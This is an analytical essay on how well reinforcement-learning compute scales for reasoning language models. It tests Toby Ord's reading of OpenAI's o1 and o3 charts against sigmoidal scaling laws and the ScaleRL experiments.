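# Reinforcement learning scaling curves since o1 and the claim that RL compute buys little

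## The claim that RL compute scales poorly

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its actions and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For large language models, the term has come to mean a narrower process in which the model writes answers to mathematics or programming problems, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. OpenAI released the first well-known one, an early version of o1, in September 2024. AI companies have since increased the computation ("compute") they use for RL by factors of ten at a time.

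How much extra RL compute improves a model is disputed. In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, using OpenAI's own charts, that it improves models little. He reads the charts as showing that ten times more compute in RL training adds about half as many points to a test score as ten times more compute used while the finished model answers. He also argues that most of what RL adds comes through longer answers, which take more compute to produce, and that the gains available for little compute end once the RL stage uses as much compute as the training before it. Any of these three claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

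### Training a reasoning model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training begins with pretraining, in which it is trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. This stage takes a lot of compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Ord gives a figure of about 10^25 FLOP.

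RL comes afterwards. *How far can reasoning models scale*, from the research group Epoch AI, works through a small example, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The model's RL stage ran for 90 steps. At each step the model made eight attempts at each of 64 problems, with answers of perhaps 10,000 tokens, and the training algorithm then adjusted the network to make successful attempts more probable. RL compute covers both writing the attempts and adjusting the network.

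The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so the model can reach it by any method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports that the model learned during RL to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that isn't working. All of these take extra tokens. Each token requires another pass through the network, and that pass takes in everything written so far, so the model can build on its intermediate results. RL teaches the model to make use of a long answer. The compute used to produce the answer is inference compute, which is needed again for every question, whereas the model is trained only once.

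Most of the argument uses scores on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 exams, its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts, another way to use more inference compute, raised o1's score to 83%.

### The slopes on OpenAI's charts

The o1 announcement included two scatter plots of accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Accuracy is measured as pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt. The compute axes are logarithmic, and in each plot the data lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord judged that each axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100.

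He then checked the RL slope against a chart from the launch video of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, which covers four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases gives the return per tenfold:

| Chart | Compute scaled | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | RL | 100x | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 | Inference | 100x | 20% to 80% | 30 |
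| o3 launch | RL | 10,000x | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Because compute is on a logarithmic axis, half the slope means that the same gain requires the square of the compute multiple. Climbing from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute. With RL compute, at 15 points per tenfold increase, the same climb takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more. That is a round figure, and at 16.5 points per tenfold increase the climb would take about 4,300 times more. A tenfold increase in RL compute is worth roughly a threefold increase in inference compute.

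Ord has broader evidence for inference scaling than for RL scaling. He found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 also climbed from 20% to 80% on another version of AIME with a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Several OpenAI models had roughly the same slope on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. He grants that other combinations of model and test flatten out early or climb more slowly. For RL he had only OpenAI's curves, all on AIME. He adds that rival laboratories' models are about as good as OpenAI's, and he takes this as a sign that nobody's RL scales notably better. That is weak support, since two companies can reach similar scores with different slopes if they use different amounts of compute.

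Epoch AI also read the o3 chart as showing a score of about 25% on AIME at the lowest compute, and o3 at ten times the RL compute of o1. The presenters never explained the horizontal axis, but Epoch AI argued that it must be RL compute alone, because a model with a ten-thousandth of the total compute would hardly score 25%. The first three orders of magnitude come from o1 and only the last from o3, so anything else OpenAI changed between the two models would affect the last part of the curve and make RL compute look more effective than it was.

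Ord links RL's shallower slope to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining the model learns from every token, while in RL it may generate thousands of tokens before getting a single right-or-wrong signal. His *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. But a constant factor can't explain a shallower slope. If RL always needs k times more compute to learn the same amount, the whole curve moves right by log k and stays just as steep. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency gets worse during training, which could happen if answers get longer. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so a curve that gains 30 points per tenfold increase in steps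 gains only 15 per tenfold increase in compute. If this happened in OpenAI's runs, the poor slope is partly a result of letting answers grow, which a different training recipe might avoid.

The main published objection concerns the data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) points out that OpenAI removed the axis numbers, that the slopes come from a handful of points, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see. It advises taking the 10,000x figure "with a grain of salt".

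*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the fuller version Ord wrote in November 2025, answers one of these complaints by reproducing a copy of the o1 chart on which OpenAI had printed relative compute numbers. These numbers support the hundredfold span on both sides. The absolute amounts are still secret, and there are still few data points. If the 33% and the 66% are each off by five percentage points, the RL return could be anywhere from 11.5 to 21.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is still below 30, so the direction of the finding looks safer than the factor of two.

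Epoch AI's other, more fundamental objection is that the half-slope in the charts reflects how two early runs went and isn't a property of RL itself. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was a small part of the total training cost, so the company had little reason to economise on it. Methods have probably improved since, and in the controlled ScaleRL experiments a better recipe had more than twice the slope of a common one.

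Newer training curves can settle much of this. They would support the claim about the slope if several laboratories using modern recipes gained about 15 points or less from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while the same increase in inference compute still added about 30 points on the same tests. They would count against it if RL gains stayed close to the inference gains over more than one order of magnitude. The comparison has to use the middle of the scoring range, because any such curve presumably flattens toward both ends.

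### Whether RL pays off only through longer answers

The claim about longer answers rests on a separate analysis, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. It compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5 (which users call Sonnet 3.6), the model Ord took to be its starting point. Using Epoch AI's data, he plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through the points. The older model sits slightly below that line. The vertical gap shows the gain from RL at equal length, and the rise along the line from there shows the further gain from longer answers.

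On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, RL added 6 percentage points at equal length, and longer answers, with reasoning up to 30 times as long, added another 28. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, RL added 9 points and longer answers 15. On a mock AIME, the gains were 4 and 45 points, though the straight line probably exaggerates this split because the older model scored close to zero, where real curves bend. So between 63% and 92% of the gain came with extra tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited RL and longer answers about equally, using the reasoning model with its thinking switched off as the equal-length case. Ord objects that even in that mode it wrote about twice as much as the older model.

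This comparison covers one pair of models and the step from no reasoning training to some. It doesn't show what a further tenfold increase in RL compute would do, which Ord calls the more important question. Outsiders can't easily answer that question because successive public models differ in many ways besides RL.

Epoch AI accepts the core of the claim but adds that RL also lets models do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference. It also notes that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so long answers may not stay expensive. Neither point contradicts the split between gains from longer answers and gains from a model that does better with the same number of tokens. The clean test is to add RL compute while holding answer length fixed. The claim stands if most of the improvement disappears, but if the improvement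 survives, RL is making the model better per token. A newer model that matches an older one's score with fewer tokens, as o3 does with o1, would be read the same way.

### When RL stops being cheap

Early increases in RL compute added little to total training compute because RL started as a small share of it. If r is RL compute as a fraction of pretraining compute, multiplying RL compute by ten multiplies the total by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r). The total rises by 9% when r is 1%, 1.8-fold when r is 10%, and 5.5-fold when RL and pretraining compute are equal. After that, each tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord took a chart from xAI, the maker of Grok 4, as a sign that the company had reached equality by July 2025, and thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it.

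It is hard to say how much room was left, because nobody outside the labs knows the starting fractions. Ord assumes, for illustration, 1% for o1 and 10% for o3. Epoch AI relays an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, an open model comparable to o1, against less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning. The last two also trained on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so their RL figures understate the compute behind their abilities. Starting from 20%, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 2.5. Epoch AI expected that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and its growth would then slow to the general pace of about fourfold a year.

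Ord's own forecast has moved a little. In October 2025 he allowed for one more jump from a further tenfold increase in RL compute before the "end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A month later he allowed for "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times. By April 2026 he was speaking of "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), a planning page from a group that commissions public reviews of research.

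The cost arithmetic holds whatever the slope turns out to be, but higher costs may not lead to slower progress. The forecast is right if companies past the point of equality raise RL compute only as fast as their total budgets and the gains from RL shrink accordingly. It is wrong if gains from RL continue at the old pace after that point, whether because budgets grew enough or because better recipes got more out of the same compute.

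### From a slope to a GPT-level jump

Ord's most quoted number is his estimate that RL would take 1,000,000 times more compute to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. Each jump from GPT-1 through GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He estimates that matching one with inference alone takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three orders of magnitude. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, which makes six.

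The doubling comes from the o1 and o3 charts, while the 1,000x figure comes from older work on the tradeoff between training and inference, none of it about RL on language models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of the game-playing program AlphaZero on the board game Hex and varied how many moves each could search before playing. Ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search. A 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Ord's earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), cited both works for the estimate that ten times more inference is worth between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining, and used 0.7 as a rule of thumb.

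A newer estimate comes from Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, who compared recent models by training compute and tokens used, and found that saving one order of training costs about 1.4 orders of inference. Because the last step doubles the exponent, small differences in the exchange rate become large ones at the end:

| Exchange rate | Inference worth 100x training | Implied RL increase |
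|---|---|---|
| Ord's figure | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
| Ord's earlier rule of thumb (0.7) | about 720x | about 520,000x |
| Ord's earlier range (0.5 to 1) | 100x to 10,000x | 10,000x to 100,000,000x |
| Jones, on Hex | 225x | about 50,000x |
| Ruiloba Portilla (1.4) | about 630x | about 400,000x |

The last row may be too high. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts for GPQA Diamond, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. That is almost exactly the rate Jones found on Hex, and it would imply an RL increase of about 43,000x.

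Scaling up RL by brute force is still not a practical route to a GPT-level jump. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase on Grok 4 would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five new data centres of the same size. Even 50,000 times more RL, starting from equality with pretraining, would multiply the training cost by 25,000. The millionfold figure, though, is the least secure number in the argument. At 15.5 points per tenfold increase, six orders of magnitude would add 93 points to a score that can only run from 0 to 100, so the straight-line trend behind the estimate would break down well before then.

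## Reading a return per tenfold from a curve that flattens

A straight line cannot continue past a score of 100%, and Ord takes the straight stretch on OpenAI's charts to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the study behind ScaleRL, gave such a curve a formula, which later work has built on:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

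R(C) is the score after RL compute C. R0 is the floor, the score before any RL, and A is the ceiling, which the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of the gain A − R0. B is the steepness of the curve. The formula holds for one model and one set of training problems, so a larger model or new problems would need a new curve.

The formula is easier to use in another form. Let f be the share of the total gain made so far, (R − R0) / (A − R0). Then

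f / (1 − f) = (C / C_mid)^B

The left side is the odds of f, which are the gain already made divided by the gain still to come. Ten times more compute multiplies these odds by 10^B anywhere on the curve, but the number of points this adds varies. Doubling the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 raises f from 50% to 67%, while doubling them from 16:1 to 32:1 raises it only from 94% to 97%.

The return per tenfold at any point is the slope of R against log10 C. The natural logarithm of the odds rises by B · ln(10) for each tenfold increase, and f changes f(1 − f) times as fast as that logarithm, so

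slope = (A − R0) · B · ln(10) · f(1 − f)

The product f(1 − f) peaks at 1/4, when f is one half. The slope at the midpoint is therefore (A − R0) · B · ln(10)/4 points per tenfold, or about 0.58 · B · (A − R0). When f is 10% or 90%, the slope is 36% of that.

The same RL method can therefore show a high or a low return depending on where a run is on its curve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, saw this in small language models trained on chess puzzles. On the easiest puzzles, their larger, better-trained models had low slopes because they already solved nearly all of them.

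A steep curve also doesn't hold its midpoint slope over a whole tenfold increase in compute. Over the tenfold centred on the midpoint, the gain is (A − R0) · tanh(B · ln(10)/4), where A − R0 is the total gain. With B at 0.30, this is 17.2% of the total gain, close to the 17.3% implied by the midpoint slope. With B at 1.70, the value Khatri and colleagues fitted to their longest run, the slope implies 98% of the total gain, but the actual gain is only 75%.

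### Ord's slopes as values of B

To put Ord's reading on this scale, take a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. A score of 20% is then odds of 1:4 and a score of 80% is odds of 4:1, a sixteenfold rise. If the rise takes 10,000 times the compute, 10^(4B) = 16 and B is about 0.30. If it takes 100 times, B is about 0.60. In other words, ten times more RL compute doubles the odds and ten times more inference compute quadruples them:

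| Score now | After 10x RL compute | Points gained | After 10x inference compute | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 11.1% | 5.2 | 20.0% | 14.1 |
| 20.0% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7 | 66.7% | 33.3 |
| 50.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 80.0% | 30.0 |
| 80.0% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 94.1% | 14.1 |
| 94.1% | 97.0% | 2.9 | 98.5% | 4.3 |

The rise from 33% to 66% on the o1 chart is about two doublings of the odds, so it also gives a B of 0.30. The o3 chart, which rises from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, gives 0.33. The o3 chart has a slightly higher B even though it gained fewer points per tenfold (15.5 against 16.5), because part of its climb was above 80%, where points are harder to gain. Its lower figure in points is therefore no sign that returns to RL were shrinking.

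The table also shows that "half as much" is only approximate. At any given score, the RL slope is exactly half the inference slope, but over a full tenfold increase in compute, the RL gain ranges from 0.37 times the inference gain when both start at 5.9% to 0.66 times when both start at 94.1%. A comparison between RL and inference should start both from the same score.

Ord's claim that RL needs the square of the inference multiple holds up better. It is true between any two scores if the two curves share a floor and a ceiling, however much they bend. A thousand times more inference compute and a million times more RL compute both multiply the odds by 64, which takes a score from 20% to 94%. A difference in ceilings would undermine the claim. If RL at a fixed answer length levelled off at 80% while longer answers took the same model to 95%, no amount of RL compute would match the longer answers.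 If RL had the higher ceiling, longer answers could not match its highest scores.

### Comparing B between studies

Ord's B of 0.30 and ScaleRL's 1.70 don't show that newer recipes scale almost six times better, because B depends on the curve's floor and ceiling. Two readings from the o1 chart give a B of 0.30 with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%. With the same readings, raising the floor to 12%, GPT-4o's score, gives 0.35, and using a floor of 20% and a ceiling of 80% gives 0.54.

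A curve with a high B can also have a small return. If B is 1.70 but the curve rises only 20 points in total, a tenfold increase in compute never adds more than about 15 points. Ord's curve has a B of only 0.30, but a tenfold increase can add up to 17 points because the curve rises from 0 to 100%.

The choice of test also affects B. Suppose half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard, each half follows a curve with a B of 1, and the hard half reaches its midpoint at 100 times the compute of the easy half. In the middle of the combined curve, the average score rises only as fast as a curve with a B of 0.33. A low B can therefore come from a wide spread of difficulty rather than from slow learning. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to held-out problems from the training collection, which may have quite a different spread of difficulty from AIME.

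The comparison is safer within one study that uses one test and one starting model. When two recipes have ceilings within 0.02 of each other, Khatri and colleagues refit both with the average ceiling before comparing B. Without a step like that, a steeper line could come from a higher ceiling, a higher B or both. For example, Epoch AI observed that ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of a common recipe. That is evidence against a fixed return for RL, but it doesn't show whether ScaleRL changed the ceiling, B or both. Across studies, it is more useful to compare the points gained per tenfold increase in compute over a stated range of scores, preferably on the same test.

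### The straight line as a short stretch of the curve

Many published curves come with a straight line instead of an S-curve. The log-linear law behind them is

R(C) = R_ref + b · log10(C / C_ref)

where R_ref is the score at a chosen reference compute C_ref and b is the return per tenfold. Shen and colleagues derive it from the sigmoidal law by a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve near one point with its tangent. Their b is the slope formula above, evaluated at C_ref. They chose the line because most of their runs stopped well before levelling off, and such runs contain too little information to locate the ceiling. The line works best around the midpoint, where the S-curve changes from bending upward to bending downward and so has no curvature.

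A constant return per tenfold describes a shallow curve well over a long range. On the S-curve with a B of 0.30, the 20% and 80% points are 10,000 times apart in compute, and a straight line through them is never more than 1.7 points off the curve in between. One question on a 15-question AIME is worth 6.7 points, so the two are hard to tell apart on a chart of AIME scores. Past 80% they separate quickly. After one more tenfold increase in compute, the line reaches 95% and the S-curve 89%. After another, the line reaches an impossible 110% and the S-curve 94%.

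OpenAI's charts allow a rough test. The o3 chart starts at 26% on the left. Four tenfold increases at o1's 16.5 points each would raise that to 92%, while an S-curve with o1's B would raise it to about 85%. The chart shows 88%, halfway between, and uses a different version of the exam, so the result doesn't support one over the other.

*EdgeBench* (2026) found that several S-curves fitted its data almost equally well. It plots scores against the time AI systems spend learning from real-world environments, not against RL compute. In the symmetrical curve used here, progress is fastest at half the maximum score. In another, the Gompertz curve, progress is fastest at about 37% of the maximum and approaches the ceiling more slowly. *EdgeBench* chose the symmetrical curve for its interpretation, not for its fit.

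The choice of formula matters most when estimating a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the first half of their longest run. It predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the run was levelling off near 65%. Their sigmoidal fit predicted the ceiling correctly, which is good evidence for using it on runs like theirs. But if a run hasn't begun to flatten, the estimated ceiling depends heavily on the chosen formula.

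### Why both formulas fit

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both laws from a simplified model of RL training. In it, the language model answers a problem by first picking a strategy from a fixed library, such as simplifying an expression or searching through all the cases, and then carrying it out. Only some strategies are valid for a given problem. RL can improve the choice of strategy, the execution, or both.

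The derivation of the scaling laws needs strong assumptions:

- Training uses a single problem, and elapsed training time stands in for compute.
- After an early phase the model executes valid strategies as well as it ever will, so only its choice of strategy still changes.
- At that point all valid strategies are equally likely, and so are all invalid ones.
- Training changes which strategies the model picks on test problems, always in a helpful direction, but not how well it executes them there.
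- A penalty for drifting away from the original model is present but vanishingly small.

The only remaining variable is u, the probability of picking a valid strategy on the training problem. It grows at a rate proportional to u²(1 − u)². Growth is slow at first because few attempts earn a reward, and slow again at the end because few attempts fail. On each test problem, the log-odds of a valid strategy move in proportion to the log-odds on the training problem. Averaging over the test problems gives the score.

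Cheng and colleagues then prove that when u rises from a to b over a stretch of training, some sigmoidal curve and some log-linear curve each stay within an error of order (b − a)² of the true score throughout. Halving a short stretch therefore cuts the worst-case error about fourfold. The main text puts the error bounds below 1% for stretches of up to 30 percentage points. But in an appendix example where u goes from 65% to 95%, the bounds are 4.9 points for the sigmoidal law and 1.75 for the log-linear one, so it is safer to describe them as a few points.

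The result explains why two different formulas can fit the same run almost perfectly, so a close fit is weak evidence for either shape. It also doesn't justify reading the fitted A as a real limit, because the proof guarantees only that some curve of the right form lies close to the data, and that curve's floor and ceiling need not equal the model's starting and final scores. The bounds also don't cover anything outside the stretch. When Cheng and colleagues extended two of their own runs, the straight line predicted one better and the S-curve the other.

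The theory is mostly a reason to be cautious about Ord's claim. It doesn't predict B for a real model, so we can't use it to tell whether 0.30 is poor or normal. The o3 chart also covers 62 points of score, about twice the widest range of u in the published error plots. Score and u are different quantities, but if they moved together, a bound that grows with the square of the range's width would be about four times looser for the o3 chart.

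### What the horizontal axis counts

Studies measure RL compute in training steps, in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in FLOP. A constant conversion factor between these units, like a constant inefficiency in RL, doesn't change the slope. For example, Shen and colleagues count 10 FLOP per token for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), or 8 if the training method doesn't also run a fixed reference copy of the model. Using the wrong figure would move every point by the same distance. If answers get longer during training, the slope does change, because later steps take more computation than earlier ones.

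Cheng and colleagues fitted the same runs against both steps and GPU-hours. They give slopes per unit of the natural logarithm, so multiplying their figures by 2.3 gives the return per tenfold. On the 2024 AIME, one run trained on mathematics gained about 18 points per tenfold increase in steps but only 13 per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. Its B fell from 1.61 to 1.23. The ratio of the slopes implies that ten times as many steps took about 24 times as many GPU-hours. Halving the slope would have required 100 times as many. Longer answers made RL look worse here, reducing the return per tenfold by a bit over a quarter.

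*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a similar shift for a different relationship, the training effort a model needs to solve problems of increasing depth. In one set of runs, effort grew as depth to the power 2.60 when measured in steps and 3.12 when measured in FLOP. A curve plotted against steps therefore makes RL look more compute-efficient than it is whenever answers lengthen during training. OpenAI's axis and Ord's argument about cost don't use steps, so a steps curve needs converting before it can be evidence against the half-slope.

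Steps are also a poor unit for comparing models of different sizes. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained models of four sizes with the same number of attempts per step. A step took 13.3 times as many FLOP for the largest model as for the smallest, or 6 times as many under another way of counting parameters.

FLOP counts leave out time lost to idle chips and slow software, so Shen and colleagues prefer them for studying the training method. GPU-hours include that time and are closer to what a company pays. A software improvement that keeps chips busier can raise the score reached in a given number of GPU-hours without making the model learn more from each answer.

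A model has a score before RL begins, but zero compute has no place on a logarithmic axis. Cheng and colleagues use that score as R0 and leave it out of the points they fit. Plotting it at the first step would distort the slope. Suppose a model starts at 20%, reaches 30% after 10 steps and 60% after 1,000. Between the last two scores, it gains 15 points per tenfold increase in steps. Measured from the starting score to the last, the gain would be about 13 points per tenfold if the 20% were plotted at step 1, and 10 if it were plotted at step 0.1.

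Early training can also be unrepresentative in other ways. Khatri and colleagues found that scores rose fast and almost linearly with compute during roughly the first pass through the training problems. They normally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, though including them made little difference for stable runs.

A run that resumes from an RL-trained model has the opposite problem, because the axis leaves out the compute used in earlier training. If that training used 9 units, going from 1 to 10 new units looks like a tenfold increase but raises the total only from 10 to 19. Restarting can also affect the score. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, the largest model's score rose from 0.564 at step 56 to 0.620 at step 104, but the restart in its training might explain some or all of the rise.

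Finally, a curve can follow one run through its checkpoints (saved copies of the model) or compare separate runs with different budgets. The checkpoints of one run share settings chosen for the whole run, so an early checkpoint may score lower than a short run with settings tuned for its budget, which makes the single-run curve look too steep. Later, the curve may look too flat because the model is repeating the same problems. In the ScaleRL experiments, more compute meant more passes over a fixed set of problems.

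Separate runs avoid this if each uses settings suited to its compute budget. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) compared such runs for RL agents other than language models. The best model size, batch size and learning rate all changed predictably with the compute budget, and the agents' skill rating rose log-linearly, consistently enough to extrapolate over as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. Comparisons of this kind come closest to answering Ord's question of what a company gets by spending ten times more on RL. But they are expensive, and most laboratories publish the path of a single run instead. The o3 chart joins o1's training to o3's, so it mixes progress within a run with differences between runs.

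## ScaleRL: controlled runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours

OpenAI's charts compare models that may differ in many ways besides RL compute. Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, avoided that problem by training the same model many times and changing one part of the training recipe at a time. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, ran it once for 100,000 GPU-hours, and presented the results at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

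### How the runs worked

Most runs used a dense model, which uses all of its 8 billion parameters for every token. A few used Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model that has 16 sets of specialised parameters but uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token.

The training problems came from Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held out 1,000 of them at random. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times, and its score was the share of correct answers. Each score averages 16,000 answers, so chance typically moves it by less than half a percentage point, and the resulting curves are far less noisy than one based on a 15-question AIME.

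At each step of the standard recipe, the model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems, 768 in total. A checker gives each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The training signal for an answer is its reward minus the average reward on the same problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5, so each right answer gets +1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This comparison within a group is the core of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method DeepSeek used for its R1 models.

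The model had about 12,000 tokens for reasoning and 2,000 more for its solution. If it was still reasoning at a point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the software inserted a phrase telling it to stop and answer. Extra RL compute therefore couldn't lengthen answers indefinitely, although they could still grow within the limit.

Most of the compute went to repeating the same problems. One pass through them takes about 1,000 steps and 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours goes through them roughly ten times. The longest run took 7,400 steps with a larger batch of 2,048. Khatri and colleagues at one point describe the 2,048 as prompts, but their standard batch of 768 counts answers. If the larger batch also counts answers, the longest run made about 18 passes. The recipe also permanently removes any problem that the model has solved in at least 90% of its attempts, so the harder problems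 were repeated more often than these figures indicate.

### Forecasting a run from its first half

To test whether early scores predict later ones, the team fitted the S-shaped curve to the longest run's scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, extended the curve to 100,000 and kept training. The later scores fell close to the extended curve. Refitting to the whole run, including the first 1,500 GPU-hours, raised the ceiling only from 64.5% to 65.5% and lowered the steepness B from 1.70 to 1.56.

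The power law fitted to the same points put the ceiling at 100% because of its shape. Its formula is R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this curve is steepest at the start and then flattens. The ScaleRL run had made about 3% of its eventual gain at 1,500 GPU-hours, and its climb kept getting steeper until the midpoint at 10,909 GPU-hours. A curve that can only flatten fits such a stretch best by staying nearly straight, which puts its ceiling far above the points.

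Starting the power-law fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, when the run had made 21% of its gain, brought the estimated ceiling down to 74%. Only a late stretch, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, gave the right answer. By then the two formulas nearly agree, because for compute well above the midpoint the S-curve becomes

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R0) · (C_mid/C)^B

which is a power law with D equal to (A − R0) · C_mid^B. The comparison was slightly uneven, since the team's search for the S-curve considered only ceilings between 45% and 80% and so could never have returned 100%. But the best fit was well inside that range, so the restriction probably made no difference.

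The forecast was an easier test than the doubling of compute suggests. On the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half tested a predicted rise of about 5% of the gain, or 3 percentage points at most. The other forecasts also began after most of the gain. On Scout, the team fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked it from there to 45,000, as the model went from 90% of its gain to 98%. For the standard 8B recipe, they fitted up to 8,000 and checked up to 16,000, as the model went from 90% to 97%.

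These results are good evidence that the curve predicts where a run will level off once it has begun to flatten, but much weaker evidence that it can do so while most of the gain still lies ahead. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applied the same formula to a different kind of training and found a similarly stable ceiling estimate, which changed by 1.6% when the last 30% of the data was removed. It still advises treating such fits as an extra measurement, not as a replacement for long runs.

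A late forecast is often enough to choose between recipes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) that making this choice is the main use of RL scaling curves. Pretraining laws help a company choose model size and the amount of data before it commits its budget, whereas RL curves help it decide which algorithm to use for a long run on a model it already has. Choosing an algorithm is a narrower question than Ord's, which is how much a larger RL budget improves a model.

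### What each tenfold increase bought

The return on compute can be calculated directly for the longest run, where B is 1.70 and the midpoint is 10,909 GPU-hours. If f is the share of the gain made so far, ten times more compute multiplies the odds, f/(1 − f), by 10^1.70, or about 50. So f is about 2% at a tenth of the midpoint compute, 50% at the midpoint, and about 98% at ten times the midpoint.

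| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,091 | 2.0% |
| 1,091 to 10,909 | 48.0% |
| 10,909 to 109,090 | 48.0% |
| 109,090 to 1,090,900 | 1.9% |

The run ended at 100,000 GPU-hours, so the last row is an extrapolation, but it barely depends on the exact fit. With the lower B of 1.56 and the same midpoint, the shares for the three tenfold increases are 47%, 47% and 2.6%.

Converting these shares to points requires the score before RL, R0, for which Khatri and colleagues give no value. But the ceiling limits the total gain to 64.5 points, so the last tenfold increase in the table adds at most 1.2 points. The two increases before it would add 16 points each, about the return Ord read from OpenAI's charts, if the total gain were 33 points, which means a starting score of about 31%. With a lower starting score, each would add more than 16 points. To match the 30 points that Ord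 found for inference compute, the model would have had to start at 2%.

The run could have beaten Ord's slope for two consecutive tenfold increases in compute, and would then have fallen far below it. Extending a straight line from the steep part of the curve would not have shown this slowdown. The model made 72% of its total gain between 5,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next tenfold increase, to 500,000, would add less than 7%.

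This counts against treating 15 points per tenfold increase in compute as a constant of RL, because the return within a single run fell from very high to almost nothing. It also gives no support to the other side's hope that a steep curve means easy progress for several more orders of magnitude. Half of Ord's comparison remains untested, because the team didn't measure how much the same model gained on the same problems from more inference compute.

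### What raised the ceiling

If a run flattens after two tenfold increases, further progress depends on raising its ceiling. The slides that Khatri and colleagues showed at ICLR put it bluntly: longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. Several of their changes did lift it. The largest runs gave these fits, with the last column calculated from B and the midpoint:

| Run | Ceiling | B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours to make 90% of the gain |
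|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard ScaleRL | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| 8B, batch of 512 | 60.5% | 1.77 | 2,818 | 9,800 |
| 8B, batch of 2,048 | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 | 39,700 |
| 8B, answers up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
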